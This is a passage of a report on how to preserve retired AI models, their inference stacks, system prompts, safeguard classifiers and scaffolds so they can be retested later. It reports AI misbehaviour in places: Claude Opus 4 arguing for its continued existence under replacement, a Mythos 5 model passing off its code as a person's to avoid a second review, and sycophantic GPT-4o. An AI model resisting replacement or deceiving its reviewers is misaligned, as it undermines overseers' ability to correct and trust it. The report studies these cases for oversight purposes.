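Dozens of companies run the same openly released models on their own systems, which provides a natural experiment. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that measures how much of a model's accuracy each service preserves. Artificial Analysis runs a reference copy of the model on its own servers, using the official weights and the developer's recommended number format and instructions. It then gives the same three tests to the reference copy and to each endpoint (one host's service for one model).

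The three tests at launch were 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about very long documents. The first was run three times and the other two ten times each. An endpoint's score is the average of its three results, each as a percentage of the reference result, so a score of 100 equals the reference.

Some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b got 22% of the tool-calling tasks right, while the reference got 37%. Hosts differ in how they extract tool calls from the model's text and how they format them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

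By November the index covered 103 endpoints for six models, and 79 of them matched the reference. An endpoint matches if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes 100.

| Model | Endpoints | Matched the reference | Below the reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 16 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 17 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
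| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 11 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 3 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |

Most of the causes that Artificial Analysis found lie outside the weights. Some hosts capped the length of answers or had time limits that cut off the longest answers. On other hosts, the model reasoned less than the reference did with the same requested settings. On two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints, the model produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference and got 48% of the academic questions right, compared with 55% for the reference. Two hosts of Meta's Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs as numbers when the tool expected text, which made many tasks fail. These hosts scored about 50% on tool calling, compared with 59% for the reference, but were within two points of the reference on the other two tests.

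All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched, so hosts can reproduce a model from good weights and good instructions. It is harder to say how often an archive would succeed. Commercial hosts sometimes give up accuracy to cut costs, which an archive has no reason to do. But hosts also have current documentation, customers who complain, and a developer who answers questions, and an archive in 2036 may have none of these.

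Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its model Kimi K2.6 so that hosts can check their own work. It consists of six tests. The first checks that the host enforces the required settings, and the host must pass it before continuing. The second is a five-minute test of reading text in images, and the third uses more varied images. The fourth is a set of mathematics problems that require very long answers, which reveal memory faults and damage from rounding that short tests miss. The last two cover tool calls and a complete programming task, though Moonshot hasn't published the programming test.

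According to Kimi, the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. The company also publishes its own scores and the settings it used to get them. On the mathematics problems, for example, its API averaged 98.4% over 32 runs, with a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 98,304 tokens. Someone restoring the model could try to match that score, but it would be of little use without the settings.

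### Faults in a developer's own service

A developer can also make mistakes when serving its own closed model. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that served the models.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, on Google's AI chips (TPUs), occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

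The third bug involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude calculated token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the best token was excluded.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

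The problems affected older models too. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12, about 18 months after that model's release. New serving code can make an old model's output worse even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that every change to such a service needs checking on all three.

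The repair also changed the model's behaviour slightly. Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and told users they might benefit from adjusting top-p. A customer who used Claude Haiku 3.5 in July, late August and October 2025 therefore used three different inference stacks. Archivists have to decide which one to preserve and record its date.

### Identical text or equal performance

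A restored model could match the original by producing the same text, token for token, or by succeeding at the same tasks equally often over many runs. Most reassessments need only equal performance. The original model gave users different answers to the same question, so there is no single answer to reproduce.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against strict determinism and treats variation as an essential property of these models. Variation is also useful when testing for dangerous behavior, because a rare harmful answer may appear only over many different tries.

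Reproducing text exactly is still useful to the engineers who restore the model. If the stack always gives the same output for the same input, any difference must come from something they changed. Exact reproduction can also help when someone disputes whether a particular model produced a particular transcript. There are separate statistical tests for whether two services run the same model.

Equal performance is hard to prove. In November the average confidence interval on the Artificial Analysis index was ±4.3 points, so an endpoint that had lost 3% of the model's accuracy would usually count as matching. That may be good enough for a customer choosing a host. An archive should be stricter and decide in advance on the largest difference, δ, that it will accept. If D is the restored model's score minus the original score, the restoration passes only if the whole confidence interval for D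 lies between −δ and +δ.

With δ set at two points, an interval from −1.5 to +0.8 passes, but one from −4 to +4 fails even though it includes zero, because the test was too small to rule out a serious loss. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs.

A match on one kind of task is also weak evidence of a match on others, as the two Muse Spark Open hosts showed. So the comparison should include the kinds of task later testers will probably care about, such as dangerous requests that the model refused and long jobs with tools.

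### What wears out

Weights don't wear out as long as someone keeps copying the file to fresh disks. The things that run them do.

Chips fail, and manufacturers stop making replacements after a few years. Each chip depends on a driver, the software that connects it to the operating system, and new drivers eventually drop support for old chips. Compilers also change, and the Claude case shows that a compiler can alter a model's output without anyone noticing. *Stochastic CHAOS* lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the things that change low-level numerical results. It also cites findings that accuracy can shift by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

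Kernels are probably the hardest part to replace. Engineers write them for a particular generation of chip, sometimes using instructions that no other generation has. The kernels for a closed model usually belong to its developer, so an outside archive can't download them the way it could download vLLM. Even a very large company finds it hard to stop relying on one type of chip. Meta uses Nvidia, AMD and its own chips to cut costs and avoid depending on a single supplier, but *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a long history of work specific to Nvidia.

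### Old chips, a port or an emulator

An archive could keep the original hardware, with its drivers and software frozen. This is the most faithful option because nothing in the calculation changes. Anthropic mentions that it splits its models across tens of chips, so the archive would need a working set of that size plus spares, though one set could serve many models of the same generation. The machines would also have to stay off the internet, because frozen software stops getting security fixes. Keeping them running gets harder every year, so this option is more reasonable for the first five or ten years than for the next twenty.

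Porting means rewriting the kernels and other software so that the model runs on newer chips. This used to take a team of specialists many months, but AI is making it much faster. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Mythos got one AI model's prompt processing (the stage in which a model takes in its input, before it starts to write) working on AMD chips in about three days, instead of up to 12 months. Mythos wrote almost all of the kernels itself.

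Anthropic gave these figures to investors ahead of its stock market listing, according to *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). The report says that the port reached a usable level of performance. An archive needs a higher standard, and the engineers presumably had a working original to compare with. Even so, if the labour of porting keeps getting cheaper, the main difficulty with an old model will be showing that the port is right.

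An emulator is a program that imitates one kind of computer on another. Libraries and hobbyists use emulators to run old games. This works well because today's computers are far faster than the ones being imitated. But a frontier model already needs many of the fastest chips of its day. Suppose a model wrote 50 tokens a second on its original hardware and ran 1,000 times slower in an emulator. Each token would take 20 seconds, and an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than four and a half days.

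The emulator would also have to copy the chip's exact rounding. Thinking Machines Lab notes that different chip instructions may add numbers in different orders internally, and manufacturers don't publish all of these details. Emulation could still help engineers check a single layer or a few tokens when a port gives suspicious results.

The best plan is probably to port the model while the old chips still work, so that engineers can run the old and new versions side by side. They should compare each later port with the original results as well as with the previous port. If each port is compared only with the previous one and is allowed to score up to two points lower, five ports in a row could lose ten points in total without failing a check.

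### What to store with the weights

An archive can store the software in a container image, a file that packages a program with the libraries it needs. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the same versions years later. But the image doesn't include the driver or the chip, so the archive has to keep the driver separately and record the exact hardware. It should also hold the source code of the kernels and the compiler, because engineers can't easily port compiled code to other chips.

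Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* is a good template for the settings file. For each reference, it lists the number and type of GPUs, the versions of the serving software and of Nvidia's programming tools, the container image, the number format, the source of the weights and the main launch options. For gpt-oss-120b, for example, it specifies eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and the programs that separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from the rest of its text.

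For another model, GLM-5.2, the methodology names a container image labeled "latest". Publishers usually move that label to each new version, so someone who downloads "latest" in 2030 will probably get different software. An archive needs to store the image itself and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes.

The archive should also include the tokenizer, the chat template, and the default temperature, top-p, output limit and reasoning effort. If the developer served the model in 8-bit form, the archive should keep those weights alongside the original 16-bit ones. A plain version of the model's code that uses 32-bit numbers and no special kernels would also help. It would be slow, but it should give nearly the same results on any chip, so engineers could check a new port against it.

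Finally, the archive needs reference outputs recorded while the model is still live. The most obvious are repeated scores on a fixed set of tasks. The model's probabilities for each next token in a fixed set of texts are a more sensitive check. In the Feynman experiment, answers that split at token 103 then differed in ways that had little to do with the size of the original error. If the text is fixed, every version of the model reads the same words, so engineers can measure the error at each token.

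The developer should record these outputs on every kind of chip that served the model. The differences between chips would show how much variation was normal while the model was in public use, and δ could be chosen on that basis. The Kimi tests took 240 GPU-hours, so this probably wouldn't take much computing. Outsiders can record some of these outputs through an API, but they usually get only the text and at most a few of the probabilities.

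A team that didn't build the archive should then try to start the model on empty machines, using only what is in storage. If a setting is missing, the people who know it will probably still be working at the company.

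## Which prompts, safeguards, tools and versions would have to be kept?

What must be kept depends on what the later tester wants to find out. A capability retest measures what the model could do at its best, while a product retest measures what a user could have got from the service on a particular date.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states which one each test used. Tests of Mythos 5 showed the model's underlying capabilities, and tests of Fable 5 showed what the public would experience.

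Test results could differ greatly depending on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity, but reports that Fable 5 made no progress on cybersecurity tasks when its safeguards blocked requests.

To retest a model's capabilities, testers need the model without its safeguard layer, but to retest the product, they need every layer as it was on the chosen date.

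### System prompts

A system prompt is usually a few pages of text, so it costs almost nothing to store. But it can be surprisingly hard to find out which prompt the model was given, as two incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025.

On May 14, someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

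In July Grok began posting antisemitic material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the team's explanation that a July 7 update to other code had reactivated a set of discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. One of the lines xAI blamed was an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line doesn't appear in the prompt history xAI had published until then. He recommended that xAI publish prompts automatically whenever it deploys them, because doing it by hand clearly wasn't working.

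Automatically copying the prompt file might still have missed the July fault, because the fault was in code that helped decide which instructions the model received. An archive should keep that code. It should also send a fixed set of test requests after every change, and at least once a day, and record the complete text that reaches the model for each one.

Outsiders can't do much of this archiving themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their frontier products. As of September 2026, xAI had not updated its prompt collection on GitHub since November 2025, although it had released newer models.

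Anthropic's published prompts go back to Claude 3 in July 2024. In April 2026 Willison used Claude Code to split them into separate files with artificial dates, so that readers can see what changed from one model to the next. However, Anthropic's *System prompts* says that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and not the versions for chats with web search. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

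A missing prompt can change a safety result. Anthropic found that its new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. Testing the weights without that prompt would reveal a fault that most claude.ai users never encountered, but including it could hide the fault even though users of other companies' apps, built on the API, did encounter it.

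### Safeguards that change under the same name

Fable 5's safeguards changed at least three times in its first two months, and the product's name stayed the same throughout.

At launch, classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detected such a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. This happened in less than 5% of sessions.

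*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's description of another safeguard, which would, without notifying users, make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models. The methods Anthropic listed were changing the user's prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and training a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model, a change recorded in the system card's changelog on June 11.

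On June 12 Anthropic suspended both models because of a US export control order. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new hacking classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocked one known way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Then on August 7 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on new data made from its rewritten rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85%. By then those switches went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

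A user who asked Fable 5 to interpret a lab result might therefore have got an answer from Opus 4.8 in early July and from Fable 5 itself in late August. To restore Fable 5 as a product, an archive would need each version of the classifiers, their trigger thresholds, and the rules for what happened after they triggered. It would also need the weights and inference stacks of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If the archive deleted Opus 4.8 as unimportant, nobody could fully restore the Fable 5 of June 2026.

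The result of a blocked request also depended on how the user reached the model. Anthropic's apps switched to Opus automatically, while the API by default returned a refusal with a reason and left the customer's software to handle it.

Some safeguards also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5. The default had standard safeguards, verified security workers got more precise ones, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was the most permissive. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a model's behaviour depends on which organization and project OpenAI has approved, and that the model behind an alias can change. The safeguards in the API also differ from those in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

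*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex rerouted suspicious requests in April. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, GPT-5.2, handled it instead. After repeated flags, GPT-5.2 could handle everything the account sent until the user got approval or the restriction expired.

These account rules can matter as much as the classifier. Suppose a model without safeguards completes a dangerous task in 80% of attempts, and a classifier blocks 99% of attempts at random. Each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, so a user who could try 100 times would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closed the account after five blocked attempts, that chance would fall to about 4%, though it would be higher if the user could open new accounts. A tester who restored the classifier but not the account rule would greatly overestimate the danger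 from a single account.

### Scaffolds

An archived agent scaffold should include its tools, with their descriptions and the code that runs them, and any memory that carries over between sessions. It should also include the rules for handling context, which determine what the scaffold keeps word for word, summarizes or drops during a long task.

Memory can help one model much more than another. When Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, letting it write and reread files improved its performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

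Scaffolds also differ in how they choose the next action. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the two that METR mostly uses. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

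METR measured how much this matters when it moved from Vivaria, the testing software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used system from AISI. It ran five models in both on the same 170 tasks. The time horizons are below, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
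| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The intervals overlap heavily for every model, but they include uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, and the tasks were the same in both systems. METR therefore also compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by about as much as GPT-4o's, but in the other direction, and that change could easily be due to chance.

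METR takes the two significant results as reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. When it repeated the comparison on its newer set of tasks, the gaps nearly disappeared. GPT-4o's horizon was six minutes in Vivaria and five in Inspect, and o3's was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. So the effect seems real but small, and seems to depend on the tasks.

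METR also found little benefit from the developers' own scaffolds. It recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%.

Other comparisons found much bigger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% with HAL's general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) summarizes a study by Starace in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks.

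The most likely reason for the disagreement is that METR compared scaffolds that were reasonably good at its tasks. A scaffold that suits the task badly can hide most of a model's ability, while the choice between two decent ones may matter little. We can't tell from the HAL figures which part of the scaffold was responsible, because different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets.

Some of the reported gaps are also partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. GPT-4o solved ten tasks with its best scaffold and six with its worst. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a repeat run with the same scaffold and settings, so GPT-4o's four-task gap is weaker evidence of a difference between scaffolds than it seems.

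Scaffolds can affect rule-following as well as ability. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), models had to apply rules on how banks should treat customers. One Qwen model was right in 93.6% of 156 cases when the scaffold included a reviewer, but in 82.1% when the model had to search for the rules. A DeepSeek model did about equally well with all five scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran six models on safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds, and found that the scaffolds' effect varied by benchmark, so a tester can't correct for a missing scaffold by a fixed amount.

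*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds when judging a model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when judging a deployed product. Someone retesting a model's capabilities in 2031 can therefore use the best scaffolds available then, but someone retesting a product needs its original scaffold, so the archive should keep it. The archive should also keep the scaffold from the developer's release-day tests, so that later testers can repeat those tests before they try anything new.

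Some scaffolds will be easy to keep. xAI has published the code of its programming agent, so anyone can store a copy. But much of the scaffold for OpenAI's Assistants API ran on OpenAI's servers. *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting the API down in August 2026, but customers could save only their side of the software.

### Websites, outside services and users' memories

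An archive can't freeze everything a deployed agent used. In July 2025, some users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It didn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" (xAI, quoted in Willison, 2025). The same weights and prompt would presumably have given a different answer before the meme existed. xAI described a similar problem when users asked Grok for its opinion and it searched for what Elon Musk or the company had said.

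The simplest substitute for a live website is a recording. While the product is in service, the archive runs a set of tasks and saves every request the agent sends and every reply it gets. Years later, a program returns the saved replies to the restored agent. This works as long as the agent sends the same requests. If it searches for slightly different words, there may be no saved reply, so the archive also needs a broader collection of pages and a search engine to search them.

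Outside services such as banks and online shops need simulations, because an agent can change things in them. A simulated bank has to record that the agent has already paid an invoice. For common software such as a mail server, the archive can install the real program and fill it with invented accounts. For someone else's commercial service, engineers would have to write an imitation, and they should check it against recordings of the real service while they still can.

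Sometimes an AI model provides the simulation, as in the τ-bench experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customers. Once Anthropic retires Haiku 4.5, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the experiment exactly, even if all the tested models are still running. The archive therefore has to keep such helper models too. They also need to be convincing, because in AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often described its results as fabricated.

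Product scaffolds are often designed for use with a person present. METR found that when GPT-5 ran in Codex without a user, it sometimes ended a task by offering to do more. A retest in a product scaffold would need a simulated user to answer such offers.

Logs show what happened in real use, but developers may not keep them for long. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability to be kept for 30 days, and then deletes it in almost all cases. If someone discovers an incident six weeks after it happened, the record will probably be gone. An archive could keep sessions for longer if users agreed, or use sessions that the developer's own staff recorded for the purpose.

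The logs have to be detailed enough to identify the cause of a failure. Sarkar saved the raw outputs, for example, but they weren't enough to tell whether some failures came from the model, the hosting service, a time limit or the testing software. A better log would include the full request, any error code, the time taken, the version of every layer, each classifier decision and the model that finally answered.

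The notes that many assistants save about their users are harder to replace. These notes are added to later conversations and can affect how the model behaves. Storing the real notes about millions of people would be a serious invasion of privacy. Instead, the developer could create a few hundred fictional users, give each one months of conversation with the live product, and save the notes it makes about them. The fictional users wouldn't cover every kind of real user, but their notes would at least have the right form and length.

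### A GPT-4o that lasted four days

Some of the model versions most worth studying never got their own names, though most archiving plans would begin with the major releases, which have names and dates.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, trying to please users even when this was bad for them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

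OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its tests hadn't stopped the update. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

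This is the kind of model that reassessment is for, since OpenAI decided only afterwards that it needed a test for sycophancy. If the weights survive, a researcher could run today's sycophancy tests on the update and on the version before it. Running both versions with both the original and the emergency prompt would give four combinations:

| | Original prompt | Emergency prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous weights** | ChatGPT before April 24 | Never the intended product |
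| **Updated weights** | ChatGPT from April 24 to 27 | ChatGPT after the Sunday night change |

Comparing the rows would show how much of the problem came from the new weights, and comparing the columns would show how much the emergency prompt helped. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If OpenAI kept the trial versions with only one change each, researchers could also test that explanation.

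An archive that saved ChatGPT's model on the first of every month would have missed the update. So would an archive that kept only one version of GPT-4o, since OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch.

### Which other versions to keep

An archive should also keep any internal version that does real work with significant permissions, even if it is never released. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, with access to company code and systems that no customer has. The Mythos 5 system card describes extensive use of this kind and gives examples of the model's shortcomings, such as an attempt to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

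The archive should keep the training snapshots on which the developer or outside testers ran the safety tests that supported the release decision. Otherwise nobody could later check the test results against the model that produced them. The archive doesn't need every snapshot, because most are never used.

For a capability retest, the most useful extra version is one without trained refusals, which developers call "helpful-only". Trained refusals are in the weights, so they remain when the safeguard layer is removed, and testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses to discuss a pathogen. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests for Mythos 5 on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It expected the snapshot and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but didn't compare them directly. A helpful-only version made from the final weights would remove that uncertainty.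 Anthropic's helpful-only model still sometimes considered refusing or holding back on biology tasks, so testers should also read the transcripts of failed attempts.

If an archive has no helpful-only version, a tester with permission to train the stored model could try to remove its refusals later. This takes skill, and the training might damage or add to the model's other abilities. But a helpful-only version would be especially dangerous if stolen, so it's reasonable to store it separately under stricter rules.

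Specialist versions belong in the archive for the same reason. OpenAI plans to remove the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on February 1, 2027. Since it refuses fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.5, it is better evidence of what approved users could do.

Customers also make their own versions by fine-tuning, which means training a developer's model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can make a model better at a dangerous task or less likely to refuse one, so an archive without any of these versions would be incomplete. But there may be many thousands of them, and their training data may be confidential. A sensible compromise would be to keep the most heavily used versions and any connected with an incident, if the customers agree. When fine-tuning produced only a small set of extra weights, the archive also has to store the exact base snapshot, because the extra weights won't work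 properly with any other.

### What should trigger a new snapshot

Prompts, scaffold code, routing rules and account rules take up little space, so the archive can save every change to them. The system that deploys a change should save it automatically, because people handling an incident are unlikely to stop and fill in an archive form. OpenAI, for example, wrote its emergency prompt during an incident late on a Sunday night.

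Weights are much larger, so developers need a rule for which ones to keep. A reasonable rule would be to keep every set of weights used to serve the public or do significant internal work, including those of classifiers and fallback models. A trial with a small share of users should count as public use if the developer used its results to decide on a release. For GPT-4o in ChatGPT, this would have meant keeping roughly half a dozen major versions from the first year.

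Some events should trigger a complete snapshot of the product, with new recordings of how it behaves on a fixed set of tasks. The clearest cases are a change to the weights, a retrained classifier, a new fallback model, a new tool that can act outside the product, and wider access for the model or its users. Any change to how the scaffold summarizes long tasks should also trigger a snapshot, though it can look like routine maintenance to the engineers who make it.

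A serious incident should trigger a snapshot of the system before anyone repairs the fault. It should also stop the automatic deletion of relevant logs, as far as the law allows. Some repairs are too urgent to wait for a snapshot, but they can go ahead immediately if the archive already has the earlier versions of every layer of the system.

### A manifest for an invented agent

Tallow is an invented product, an agent that does office work for small companies. It reads email, searches the web, runs code and pays invoices. The manifest below describes Tallow as it was at noon on October 14, 2026. Every stored file would also have a hash.

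| Item | What the archive holds | Capability retest | Product retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Weights of the September 30 snapshot | Essential | Essential |
| Helpful-only model | Version of the same snapshot without trained refusals | Essential | Not needed |
| Inference stack | Software, tokenizer, chat template, settings and hardware record | Essential | Essential |
| System prompts | All versions for web, phone and API, with samples of the complete text the model received | Useful | Essential |
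| Product scaffold | Code for the agent loop, memory, summaries and prompt assembly | Useful | Essential |
| Tools | Tool descriptions and the programs behind them | Useful | Essential |
| Release-day tests | Tasks, test scaffold, scores and full transcripts | Useful | Useful |
| Classifiers | Weights, rules and thresholds of input filter 7 and output filter 4 | Not needed | Essential |
| Routing | Rules for switching models, plus the fallback model and its inference stack | Not needed | Essential |
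| Account rules | Access levels, limits on use and penalties for flagged requests | Not needed | Essential |
| Outside world | Recorded web pages, a mail server with invented accounts and a simulated bank | Useful | Essential |
| User memories | Notes on 300 fictional users | Useful | Useful |
| Session logs | 5,000 sessions recorded with consent, with timings and classifier decisions | Useful | Useful |
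| Reference runs | Repeated results on fixed tasks, for the model alone and for the whole product | Essential | Essential |
| Fine-tuned versions | Extra weights from 20 customers who agreed | Useful | Useful |
| Change log | Start and end time of every version of every layer | Useful | Essential |

The helpful-only model is essential here because Tallow's ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests. It would be useful but not essential if testers had permission to train the refusals away themselves. User memories would become essential if the retest was about sycophancy or anything else that might depend on stored information about the user.

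Suppose that in 2031 a bank traces a fraud to Tallow and asks whether the agent could have sent a series of fake invoices on October 8, 2026. A tester who restored the October 14 product would see it refuse to send them. But according to the change log, input filter 7 replaced filter 6 on October 9, the day after the fraud. With filter 6, the October 8 prompt and a simulated mailbox, the tester can find out whether the agent would have sent the invoices.

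## What have developers promised, and what does it cost to keep a retired model?

Outsiders can't build an archive like Tallow's by themselves, because they don't have the weights of closed models. Anyone can retest such a model in 2031 only if its developer has kept it. Anthropic has made a detailed public promise to keep models, and OpenAI's chief executive has made an informal one about a single model.

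### Anthropic's promise

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models deployed for significant internal use "moving forward". It said it would keep them for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

It isn't entirely clear which models the promise covers. "Moving forward" seems to exclude internal models from before the announcement. The text doesn't define "significant" or "model", so it's unclear whether a quiet update under an old name, like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, would count. Claude Mythos 5 may not count as publicly released because it went only to vetted partners, but the promise still protects its weights because Fable 5 has the same weights.

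Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the inference stack, system prompts, scaffold or safeguards. A generous reading might include the classifiers that protected Fable 5, since classifiers are models too. Anthropic may well keep all of these things anyway, but it could probably delete the launch version of Fable 5's biology classifier without breaking the promise.

Anthropic will also preserve a report on each model it deprecates. For the report, it interviews the model about its development, use and deployment, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, the answers of Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5) were generally neutral about its retirement. They included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote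 a standard protocol and published a support page.

Some people who talk to Claude models a lot distrust these interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of them in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. One, a commentator called Thebes, wants outsiders to conduct some interviews because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz doubts that the more expressive answers outsiders get are truer, since both kinds of answer depend on the setting. He would gather interviews from many settings, which requires a running model.

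Anthropic gives four reasons for these steps. Retirement can create safety risks, because some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. It is a loss for users who value a particular model. It restricts research on past models, including comparisons with newer ones. Finally, and "most speculatively", models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

The safety reason is that a model may misbehave when it faces retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it was going to be replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no ethical option, it behaved in ways Anthropic calls concerning.

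The four reasons don't include looking for dangers that the first tests missed, though that could count as research on past models. The omission may affect what gets kept. Anthropic needs the weights and perhaps the interview to respect a model's preferences, but a tester would also need the classifiers from June 2026 to find out what Fable 5 would have told a stranger that month.

Anthropic hadn't changed the wording of the promise by October 2026. It also says on its list of deprecated models that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

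### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

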